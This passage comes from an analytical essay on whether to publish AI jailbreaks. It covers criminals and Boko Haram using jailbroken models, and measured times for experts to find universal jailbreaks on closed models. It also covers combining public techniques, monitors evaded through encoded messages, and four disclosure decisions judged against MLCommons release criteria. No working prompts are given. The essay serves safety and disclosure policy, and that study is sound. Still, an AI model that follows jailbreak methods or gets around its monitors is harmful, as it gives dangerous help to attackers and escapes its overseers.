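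In 82 days, the tutorial became a product that customers could use without understanding it. Trim needed very little money, as a reseller on Telegram supplied access to Claude for $4 through an API key, a code that lets software use a model through someone's account. Cato's research confirms that the product worked, but not that any customer used it in an attack.

### Criminals who used jailbreaks

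Attackers' own records are stronger evidence of actual use. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, of chat logs and coding sessions that hackers accidentally left exposed online. Hackers of all skill levels were using AI, mostly closed models, to develop attacks and find exploitable flaws, and they easily got past the models' safeguards.

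Anyone who wants to avoid refusals and monitoring can download an open model, so these hackers presumably thought the closed models were worth the trouble of jailbreaking. The sample may be skewed, though, because it consists of people careless enough to expose their files, and more careful criminals may behave differently.

The most detailed individual case is the security company Trend Micro's investigation of a Russian speaker called "bandcampro". Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026) reports that bandcampro had been running a mostly manual fraud aimed at Trump supporters and conspiracy theorists since 2021. Bandcampro then used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini to help distribute malicious software, impersonate an American veteran and run a Telegram channel with about 17,000 followers. Lyons's *A Russian speaker and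 jailbroken Gemini went on a hacking spree* (2026) adds that bandcampro was not very skilled, emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets and used 73 API keys, probably stolen.

Trend Micro also traced more than 200 sessions with Gemini between 19 March and 21 April 2026. According to thenote.app's summary, *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure*, the sessions led to control of eight computers in a dental clinic and access to its patient database. In this case investigators could connect a jailbroken model to particular victims, which nobody has done for the offers on Telegram.

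It is less clear how much the jailbreak contributed. The fraud had been running for four years when bandcampro started using Gemini, and much of what bandcampro wanted, such as posts in the voice of an invented veteran, may not have been recognizable as harmful. The jailbreak probably helped most with the technical work, which a person with little skill would otherwise have had to learn or pay for.

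### Boko Haram's training

Reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains its members in jailbreaking come from a single study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. The study is based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees said both of the group's main factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, repair weapons and help design explosive devices.

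The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISIS has offered training in prompting and jailbreaking since 2023, and that it taught Boko Haram commanders how to get around safety filters. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, reports that one faction, the Islamic State West Africa Province, also received encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions. Former commanders told Juelich of dedicated AI teams of five to 20 people. According to the study, similar training has probably reached other ISIS affiliates, because ISIS usually shares technical skills across its branches.

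According to Small Wars Journal (2026), interviewees mentioned three methods: jailbreaking, deceptive prompting and using multiple accounts. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards", which is a more modest claim than some headlines make.

This testimony comes from 27 people who were there, so it is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't include a record of what the models answered. The former members may misremember or exaggerate, and they can only describe the safeguards that existed before they left. The interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), so much of the use they describe must be older than the current models. The many press accounts all rest on these same interviews, so their number doesn't strengthen the evidence.

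Some of the help may not have needed a jailbreak. One former member told Juelich that a user could simply ask how to build a bomb and get an answer. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* reports a test of 27 leading models with simple, single questions. Around a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help. Open models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request. If these results are typical, keeping jailbreak techniques secret would leave much of the problem unsolved, because plain questions often work.

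According to a news report excerpted on the link blog skybrian, analysts and US officials expect AI to change terrorism gradually because terrorist organisations tend to be cautious about new technology. The training sessions that Juelich's witnesses describe suggest that parts of Boko Haram were keener to adopt it.

### What takedowns can reach

There is little direct evidence on what platforms achieve by removing jailbreaks. In 2023 Shen and colleagues alerted FlowGPT, the website with the most jailbreaks in their collection, and its security team opened an investigation. When a different website devoted to jailbreaks stopped updating after May 2023, people kept sharing them elsewhere.

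A family of jailbreaks becomes harder to remove as it spreads to more sites. Suppose each site independently has a 90% chance of deleting every copy of a family, an invented and probably generous figure. A family on two sites would then disappear completely with a probability of 0.9², or 81%. For a family on seven sites, the average for the large families, the probability would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%, even if nobody reposted it.

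Takedowns should therefore work best on obscure jailbreaks. Removing these may still be useful, because they can be very effective. Of 129 prompts the team sampled from the smaller families, 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time on the March version of GPT-3.5.

The threat of detection can also slow a technique's spread, as it seems to have done with the family of jailbreaks that stayed on Discord for months. But it pushes people into private groups, where developers can't see what they share. A platform that removes a jailbreak without telling the developer may delay a fix.

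Closed developers can also act against the users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate. Such a report can't show how many operations went unnoticed.

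Expelling a user also doesn't necessarily end their access. Bandcampro had dozens of keys that probably belonged to other people, Boko Haram's members used several accounts, and Trim paid $4 for access. Making stolen access scarcer might hinder misusers more than deleting prompts does, because a copied prompt can be replaced for free.

### Papers or each other

Where the source of a method is known, misusers mostly learned from one another. Boko Haram's commanders learned from ISIS instructors, and Trim's readers learned from Trim. The users in the 2023 study copied and improved each other's prompts, and they had started months before the Carnegie Mellon paper came out. None of these accounts cites a research paper as the source. This is only weak evidence that papers played no part, since criminals don't document their sources and a method can pass through several people before it reaches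 them.

Ideas also move from forums into research. Shen and colleagues note that academic methods for generating jailbreaks automatically often start from prompts that users had posted online. They then published their whole collection of 1,405 jailbreaks online, with plans to update it twice a year. They did so to help defenders, but the collection also means that people who want to misuse models no longer have to search for these prompts in 14 different places.

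The distinction between researchers and forum users is unclear. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish their findings on X, where developers, hobbyists and criminals can all read them.

Papers probably matter most when they supply something forums lack, such as a program that produces new jailbreaks after a developer has blocked the old ones. Few of the amateurs in the 2023 data could have written such a program, but they could use someone else's, perhaps without ever learning that the method came from a paper.

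## How quickly testers find new jailbreaks

The studies of software flaws counted how often two parties find the same flaw. For jailbreaks, the time it takes to find another technique that works usually matters more, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't care which technique they use. If finding another takes ten minutes, keeping one technique secret delays them by about ten minutes.

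The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the most systematic timings of how long testers take to find new jailbreaks. The institute, a government body founded in 2023, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its staff pose as attackers and try to get past a system's safeguards. By December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested.

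### Ten minutes and seven hours

The institute measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works broadly and leaves the answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This definition excludes tricks that make a model comply but ruin its answers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Xander Davies (2025) likens such an attack to a recipe that a user can rely on for accurate, harmful information, as opposed to a single toxic remark.

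Its best-known result compares two leading models, released six months apart, that testers tried to jailbreak to get help with biological misuse. The older model took ten minutes to jailbreak, because an attack that was already public worked on 98% of requests. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, because the tester had to invent a complex new attack, which worked on 89% of requests.

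The 40-fold figure compares the time taken to apply a known attack to the older model with the time taken to invent a new one for the newer model. The ten-minute result therefore mainly shows that the older model's developer had failed to block a known attack. Inventing a new attack on that model might have taken longer. The improvement is still real, since someone using only published material could have broken the older model but apparently not the newer one.

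How long a single search takes also depends on luck. If a tester had the same chance of success in every minute and the average search took seven hours, one search in ten would end within 44 minutes and one in 20 would last more than 21 hours. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

### Harm areas, companies and open weights

The time testers take to jailbreak one model for one kind of request is a poor guide to how long other models or requests will take. The table combines the institute's timings with those in Davies's talk.

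| What the testers compared | Shorter search | Longer search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older and newer model, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Two companies' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

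Models are harder to jailbreak on biology because companies have spent the most on defending it, often with dedicated classifiers. A strict classifier also disrupts fewer harmless uses in biology than in other subjects. Davies thinks this difference between subjects explains why people can post a new model's harmful answers on social media almost as soon as its developer publishes impressive test results. The posts usually concern subjects that the strongest safeguards don't cover. Even within a well-defended area, the AI Security Institute found some malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

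It is unsurprising that finding a jailbreak for an open-weight model took only 20 minutes, given how easily its safeguards can be removed. It is more surprising that so many closed models were no better. Their developers could have made an attack take hours, but on many subjects an expert needed only 10 to 30 minutes. In late 2025, jailbreaks took much longer to find in a closed model only where its developer had put effort into safeguards. The developer of a closed model could still fix a jailbreak after it was found.

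In a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan AI, people attacked models from several companies. Differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), although some researchers had hoped that models would become harder to fool as they grew more intelligent. A more capable model can even be easier to jailbreak if its monitor hasn't improved as much, for example when the attacker and the model exchange messages in an encoding that the monitor can't read.

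Developers therefore have to work for each extra hour of resistance to jailbreaks, separately for each subject. Davies adds that whenever defenders have improved, the institute's attackers have found more sophisticated methods, and he thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it".

### Several rounds against GPT-5.6 Sol

Safeguards against hacking are harder to build than safeguards for biology, because much of hacking looks like ordinary security work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of closed models released in July 2026, describes the company's attempts to find universal jailbreaks before attackers did. Its automated searches used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one A100 graphics processor.

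OpenAI then tested the best attack from these searches on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, the flagship model, Sol, solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, Sol initially solved 10.0% of the tasks under the same attack. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it solved none.

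That zero applies to one attack. The UK institute tested the system over several rounds, and OpenAI improved it in response to each set of findings. In every round the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, without seeming to make it less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's testers had also found a universal cyber jailbreak in the previous model, GPT-5.5, that worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied.

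The institute's repeated success matters more than the number of hours it took. If there had been only a few jailbreaks, OpenAI's fixes should have left none to find in the later rounds. An embargo on any one of these techniques would have kept it from attackers until the fix, but a group with the institute's skill and access would have found another by the end of the week.

OpenAI gave the institute access that few groups have. The institute could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and could see in real time how the classifiers labelled each exchange. An ordinary attacker sees little more than an answer or a refusal, and has to guess which layer of the system was responsible. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need at least as many hours as the institute did.

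OpenAI's figures for its monitoring system help explain why developers fear universal jailbreaks most. The system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber examples in a deliberately difficult test. If each step of an attack had an independent 19.4% chance of slipping through, five steps in a row would succeed about 0.03% of the time. With a universal jailbreak, the misses are no longer independent, because the same technique works at every step.

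### A thousand hours on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic reported a very different result a month earlier. Before releasing Claude Fable 5, it invited outsiders to look for flaws through a bug bounty, and they found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Outside organisations that specialise in attacking AI systems also failed to find one, according to a company statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. However, Anthropic acknowledged that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

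A search that finds nothing still gives some information about how long a successful one would take. If testers had a constant chance of success per hour and the average search took *m* hours, the chance of finding nothing in 1,000 hours would be

e^(−1000/*m*)

This falls below 5% when *m* is less than about 334 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. The bounty's results are therefore hard to reconcile with an average much shorter than that.

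These figures can replace the invented rates in the earlier calculation about secrecy. An expert who searched 160 hours a month and needed 334 hours per jailbreak would find about 0.5 a month. That was the fastest rate in the earlier table, and it gave attackers a 39% chance of finding a jailbreak before a fix that took one month. Since 334 hours is a minimum, one expert would probably find fewer, though ten would find ten times as many as one. At seven hours per jailbreak, a single expert would find about 23 a month, and keeping any one of them secret would give almost no protection.

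The assumption of a constant chance favors Anthropic. A thousand people who each spend an hour will mostly try the same obvious ideas, while one expert who spends a thousand hours learns from each failure. The bounty's total hours don't show which case it was closer to. The institute's partial success in a short time suggests that the best attackers could need far less than 334 hours.

Ranking the two companies on these results would also be rash, since the institute had an inside view of OpenAI's safeguards and a bounty hunter may have had much less. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on security policy from disclose.io, nevertheless describes the GPT-5.6 finding as the same pattern that forced Fable 5 offline. It also relays the view that GPT-5.6's jailbreaks were arguably worse, because they were universal and let users develop exploits as well as identify flaws.

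Narrower jailbreaks of Fable 5 seem to have been easier to find. The bug-bounty company 0DIN claims in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that it had 11 working ones when the reported bypass became news. 0DIN sells the discovery of jailbreaks, so it has an interest in reporting a high count. Even if all 11 were genuine, they wouldn't contradict Anthropic's result, which concerned only universal jailbreaks.

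### Results for the GPT-6 generation

OpenAI's next flagship model did better than Sol in the company's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that four private testing organisations found no qualifying jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to do what OpenAI's policies forbid without making it much worse at the task. The testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them.

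OpenAI's own searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added mitigations. Its testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. Old cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits, and neither did systematic variations on established ones. In 2023, by contrast, small wording changes revived many of the jailbreaks that OpenAI had blocked in GPT-3.5. If the new result holds up outside the company, OpenAI's fixes now cover families of techniques better than they used to.

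In a separate test without classifiers or other outside safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For severe biological requests, the figures were 98.2% and 10.3%. These comparisons favour Astra because attacking programs had written the prompts to defeat older models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training Astra, so the model is less likely to have merely learned to recognise the test. About one cyber prompt in 12 still got through, and an attacker can keep trying until the classifiers or an account ban stops them.

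Astra's card describes no jailbreak test by the UK institute, so it doesn't show whether the institute's experts would still need only hours to find a jailbreak. A comparison across Claude models has a similar gap, because Anthropic gave the institute access to Claude Mythos 5 before release but not to Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, so the institute presumably couldn't repeat its early tests on Fable 5.1 either.

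Expert hours may also become a poor measure of how hard jailbreaks are to find. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does the searching, the difficulty depends on computing time and on how many attempts the developer allows before closing the account. A person who couldn't have spent seven productive hours searching by hand could perhaps run the program, if they could get it.

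### Combining techniques that are already public

Attackers may not need to invent new techniques to jailbreak some models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention tests of four models in which simple published techniques were enough to build tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release.

Combining techniques easily produces such large numbers of jailbreaks. Suppose researchers and hobbyists have published 20 techniques, and an attacker can use any three together, which gives 1,140 possible combinations. If one in ten defeats a model's safeguards, the attacker has 114 universal jailbreaks to choose from. A researcher who finds one of these and keeps it secret leaves attackers the other 113. Withholding a new, 21st technique achieves a little more, because it denies attackers 190 further combinations, but they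 keep the original 1,140.

The same arithmetic can help the defender. If a developer blocks one working combination, 113 others remain. Making ten of the 20 techniques useless removes nearly 90% of the possible sets of three, leaving 120, of which about 12 would work if the success rate stays the same.

Testers found jailbreaks on this scale in only two of the four models, although published techniques are equally available against all of them. This fits the institute's finding that resistance depends on how much each company has invested. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that one outside tester had made single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and that the model had complied with none. Single requests are easier for a model to resist than a long conversation that combines techniques, but the older of the institute's two models would have failed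 even the single-request test.

Keeping a new technique secret therefore helps least with the weakest models. Their attackers already have plenty of techniques that work, and the developer could start by blocking the published ones. For a model that resists every public technique, a new universal jailbreak may take weeks of skilled work to find, and publishing it before a fix would spare attackers all of that work.

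### Expert testers and ordinary attackers

The testers who achieved these times are specialists, and some have attacked models full time for years. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack on the newer of the two models it tested. Unlike invited testers, attackers also risk losing access when their attempts are detected. OpenAI can restrict or ban an account that repeatedly sets off its monitors, although the criminal market described earlier offered replacement access for a few dollars.

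Novices don't have to search for a jailbreak once somebody shares one that works. The time experts take to find a jailbreak therefore gives a reasonable estimate of when a determined group will have one, but not of when thousands of people will.

Getting a model to comply is also easier than getting useful help from it. The institute warns that its success rates don't measure whether an answer was correct, or whether a novice could act on it. For hacking, a benchmark such as CyberGym can help by checking whether the jailbroken model completed the task. Biology has no such quick check, because a plausible laboratory procedure may fail for reasons that only appear when somebody tries it.

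Anthropic relied on this distinction when it disputed the hacker's screenshots of Fable 5. It said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic was judging its own product, but this is a reasonable objection to any count based on compliance.

OpenAI reports that its model Astra, with safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio, an organisation that tests biological safeguards, thought it should refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%. Astra also refused more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1% for Sol. SecureBio noted in its assessment of Sol that the answers Sol gave to requests it should have refused varied substantially in how risky they were, so the 17.1% of requests that Astra didn't refuse can't be read as a rate of dangerous help.

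## Publish, publish in part or withhold: four decisions

Someone who finds a jailbreak can announce that it exists, publish how often it works, describe the method or release a finished prompt. They can share each of these with a different audience at a different time. Four decisions from 2024 to 2026 cover most of this range.

| Decision | What the public got | Who knew first | Reason given | What followed |
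|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | The method and test results | Academics and rival developers | To speed up work on a fix | Partial fixes at Anthropic, little public evidence about other companies |
| Pliny the Liberator, June 2026 | Screenshots and an alleged system prompt | Apparently nobody | To "liberate" the model | Anthropic denied that its core safeguards had failed |
| Rich Barton-Cooper, 2026 | Success rates and a general description | Developers, from September 2025 | To warn people without arming attackers | Some developers fixed it, others released new models that were still vulnerable |
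| Pliny the Liberator, July 2026 | Only the claim that a universal jailbreak existed | Unknown | Fear of model bans | No known release, confirmation or fix |

### What each finder released

In 2024, Anthropic found that attackers could use very long prompts to overcome a model's refusals, a method it called many-shot jailbreaking. Some models had recently become able to read the equivalent of several novels at once, which made room for such prompts. The attack worked on Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models and on two open-weight ones, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Anthropic told researchers at universities and rival companies about it in confidence, started work on mitigations and then published the method.

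Anthropic gave three reasons for publishing. The problem was hard to fix, so the company wanted more people working on it. Researchers had already studied shorter versions of the attack, so somebody else would probably find the long version soon. And Anthropic didn't think the models of the time posed catastrophic risks.

Pliny's June 2026 posts came within days of Claude Fable 5's release. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Pliny claimed to have used multi-agent prompting, which spreads the work over several AI agents, and also published what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt. Anthropic has not confirmed that the prompt is genuine. Neither VPNCentral nor SecurityWeek mentions any earlier report to Anthropic.

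Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 had not written some of the posted answers is plausible. SecurityWeek reports that the system automatically hands requests on sensitive subjects, such as hacking or biology, to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Someone could therefore get an answer in a Fable 5 session that Fable 5 didn't write. Screenshots don't establish which model answered or whether the content was correct.

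Barton-Cooper found a jailbreak by accident in September 2025, while building a tool that generated realistic examples of AI misbehaviour for training monitoring systems. The plan had been to release the tool's code. Two or three hours of changes turned one of the tool's prompts into a template that could hold any harmful request. Within about three days, the template had worked on three of four leading models without being adapted to any of them.

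Barton-Cooper notified the developers that could be reached and published results for 23 models from seven companies the following year. The test used 179 requests for help with weapons or hacking. An automated judge scored the answers, and only those with the top score for detail and helpfulness counted as successes. The table gives the success rates for six of the models, with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a request before answering.

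| Model | Open weights | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 99% | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 34% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 100% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 0% | 0% |

An expert at SecureBio reviewed some of the biological answers from Gemini and Grok models. Some were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but the models had given extensive, usable detail on especially dangerous topics. Barton-Cooper kept the jailbreak prompt private but offered an unredacted account to affected developers and government AI safety institutes. Barton-Cooper also published an experiment on which parts of the prompt mattered most, but numbered the parts instead of naming them.

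In July 2026, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it, fearing that publication would lead to model bans. There appears to be no public record that anyone confirmed the technique, that Pliny later released it or that a developer fixed it. The jailbreak may be universal, may work more narrowly than Pliny claimed or may not exist.

### The case for publishing

Barton-Cooper's case only partly supports a common argument for publication, that attackers already know the technique. Other researchers had already documented every component of the prompt, and Pliny independently built a similar jailbreak soon afterwards. But the combined prompt still worked against several models that had presumably been trained against the separate techniques, so publishing the finished text would have saved an attacker some work.

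The argument also gets weaker as developers learn from old attacks. The bug-bounty company 0DIN claimed 11 working jailbreaks of Fable 5, compared with 130 of Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 of Opus 4.8 in its catalogue tests. The decline is somewhat exaggerated because Fable 5's withdrawal cut the testing short, but most of what attackers knew about the older models seems to have stopped working on the new one. Publishing a new technique that defeats such a model therefore helps attackers more than publishing another jailbreak of Opus 4.7 would have.

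By that standard, Pliny's July technique would be the worst of the four to publish if it worked as claimed. It would also be the most useful for developers to see.

A second argument is that defenders need the information, though which information they need depends on who they are. Anthropic's 2024 publication made sense partly because no one had a complete fix. Anthropic trained a model to refuse the long prompts, but the attack still succeeded once the prompt was long enough. Checking and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, reducing the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test. Other developers needed to understand the mechanism to build a similar defense, and academics could look for better methods.

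A business choosing between models needs much less information. Barton-Cooper's success rates, without the prompt, were enough to warn it that some products were far weaker than others. The developers needed the prompt, but could receive it privately. Pliny's June posts were less useful to defenders because they made an alarming claim that outsiders couldn't check. The July announcement gave outsiders even less information, and the developers didn't know what to fix unless Pliny told them privately.

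Publication may also put pressure on developers. It made software vendors issue patches sooner, but the four jailbreak cases provide little evidence of a similar effect. In 2024, Anthropic began its mitigations before it published. The public claim in June 2026 was publicly denied, and no fix for Pliny's technique is documented. Barton-Cooper's results are the most informative because the private reports came long before publication. They suggest that private reporting works with only some companies.

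Grok models were among the easiest to jailbreak with the prompt in late 2025. Grok 4.5, the newest one tested, complied with only one of the 179 requests with reasoning on, and that answer was incomplete. Its developer may have fixed this jailbreak or improved the model's safeguards for other reasons. Other companies kept releasing new models without addressing the problem. By then, far more than the 90 days customary before disclosure in software had passed, so publishing the scores was a reasonable way to increase the pressure on these companies without giving attackers the prompt.

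A company can also wrongly believe it has blocked a jailbreak technique. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from 5 December, relays a complaint from a researcher who found seven jailbreaks with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's CERT. Two worked on Claude. The researcher says Anthropic marked both "resolved" after they were reported, but one still worked later with the same prompts, and the company didn't answer further messages. This is only the researcher's account, and it comes from a secondary source. If it is accurate, a private report with no deadline and no independent retest can leave users exposed while everyone assumes the problem is fixed.

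### The case for withholding

Ready-made methods help people who couldn't have devised them. Anthropic's 2024 paper described a simple approach, but readers still had to turn it into a working attack. With Barton-Cooper's template, a user only had to insert a request, and the same text worked on several companies' models. Its success rate averaged 47% for hacking and 37% for the other categories. A person with little skill can also act on hacking advice without a laboratory or rare materials. Withholding the prompt therefore makes most sense for this kind of finding, even though a skilled attacker could probably have built something like it.

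Publishing the success rates carries a smaller risk, because attackers can use them to choose which models to try first. Barton-Cooper acknowledged this trade-off. It seems acceptable, since attackers can get the same information by trying a few models, while most customers have no practical way to run such a test. A general description is harder to judge, because one that names the prompt's components and explains how they fit together may be almost as useful as the prompt itself to someone with a little patience.

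It also matters that some models can't be fixed. People had already downloaded Llama 2 and Mistral 7B when Anthropic published in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was as vulnerable to Barton-Cooper's prompt as the worst open-weight models, but Anthropic has since retired it, whereas DeepSeek can't retire the copies of V4 Pro that people have downloaded.

Anyone with an open-weight model's weights can remove its refusals without a jailbreak prompt, which weakens the case for keeping the prompt secret. The prompt would be more useful to people who rent the model and can't alter its weights, but their hosting company can still add a classifier.

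Pliny stayed silent in July out of fear that a published jailbreak might lead to everyone losing access to the model, not out of concern about unskilled attackers. A month earlier the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and 0DIN blames Pliny's viral posts for this. But in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic said the government had described a narrow technique, which "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and repair its flaws. That doesn't match Pliny's posts about explosives and other sensitive topics. The posts may have added to the government's alarm, but there is no good evidence that they caused the order.

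Even if Pliny misjudged the cause, a finder who expects a government to act against the model will be tempted to tell no one, including the developer. Pliny's compromise of announcing a universal jailbreak without publishing it did little to avoid these problems, since an announcement could alarm a regulator as much as publication would and gives the developer no details to work with.

### Release criteria in the MLCommons benchmark

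The finders in these cases had no common standard for deciding what to release. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for a related decision. MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems. Its benchmark, released in October 2026, measures how much less safe a model becomes when someone applies known jailbreak techniques to harmful requests.

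The criteria cover five properties of the weakness:

- Severity is how bad the harm could be.
- Transferability is whether the attack works on other models.
- Scalability is how easily people could use it many times over.
- Patchability is whether anyone can fix it.
- Downstream consequences are the further effects of making the information public.

The five criteria rest on a more basic test, which is whether the information greatly reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit a weakness. Information that only documents the weakness is safer to release. The paper doesn't weight the criteria or set cut-off points, so two careful people could apply them to the same finding and disagree.

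These criteria help to explain the earlier decisions. The long-prompt attack of 2024 worked on different companies' models and was hard to patch, which counted against publishing it. But the models could do little harm at the time, and Anthropic gave this proper weight. The same decision would be harder in 2026, because the models can do more damage. Withholding Barton-Cooper's prompt was clearly right on these criteria, because it transferred well, needed no adaptation and produced dangerous answers, and several of the vulnerable models could not be fixed.

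MLCommons added two rules for its own release. It treated every publication as irreversible, and it judged material by its worst realistic harm rather than its average expected harm. For each type of content, it also asked whether the content had any lawful purpose and whether attackers mainly lacked information or something else, such as materials. The second question is useful for jailbreaks in general, because a chatbot's explanation does little to help someone planning an attack who already has the knowledge but can't get the ingredients.

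Judging by the worst case tends to favour secrecy, since almost any finding about weapons has a terrible worst case. MLCommons, however, expects to publish each model's results on child sexual exploitation content in future. Such content has no lawful purpose, but child-safety experts advised that the results would help organisations that respond to this abuse. For weapons capable of indiscriminate harm, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results averaged across models.

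The first release tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, and reported results for 11 jailbreak techniques. On average, the techniques raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. For the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, the share rose by about 21 percentage points. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. These three may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused, or they may have failed to understand the altered request.

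MLCommons published an overall grade for each model and average results for each category of harm and broad type of attack. It withheld the exact techniques, prompts and code from the public, reserving them for authorised auditors and researchers. Barton-Cooper similarly made scores public and kept a prompt private. The techniques MLCommons used had come from published research, practitioners and community submissions, so withholding them mainly denied attackers a convenient collection rather than new knowledge. Secrecy was also meant to stop developers from training a model to refuse the exact test prompts, which could improve its grade without making it safer.

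Results for each model in each category also stayed private because they weren't accurate enough. The automated judges made too many errors, and 24 requests is a small sample. If a model gives unsafe answers to three of 24 requests, its true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 31%, even with a perfect judge. An inaccurate score could send attackers to a model and drive customers away from it. The five criteria don't include a claim's accuracy, but it would have been relevant to Pliny's June posts too.

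### Can an agent rebuild a tool from its paper?

Researchers who publish in part assume that the missing part is hard to supply. They may publish a paper but withhold the code, expecting that few readers could write it themselves. That is less certain now that coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, could do the work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio tested the assumption on biological AI tools, such as those that design proteins. Developers sometimes keep these tools closed to limit misuse, and AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) notes that this protection may fail if agents can reconstruct a tool from limited public information.

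In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 12 hours each on a single mid-range graphics processor, without internet access. The agents received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool, and had to build and train their own version. A separate computer then scored that version on test material the agent had never seen. Each agent made three attempts at each tool under each condition, for 72 attempts in all.

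The simplest tool is a closed program for designing drug-like molecules, which the paper leaves unnamed for commercial reasons. The second, ProteinMPNN, proposes an amino acid sequence that should fold into a given protein shape. The third and most complex, RFdiffusion3, generates new protein structures. The table gives average scores for the first two as a percentage of the original tool's score.

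| Agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper | Molecule tool, abstract only | Molecule tool, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% | 101.6% | 100.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% | 100.8% | 99.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% | 100.7% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% | 100.5% | 99.9% |

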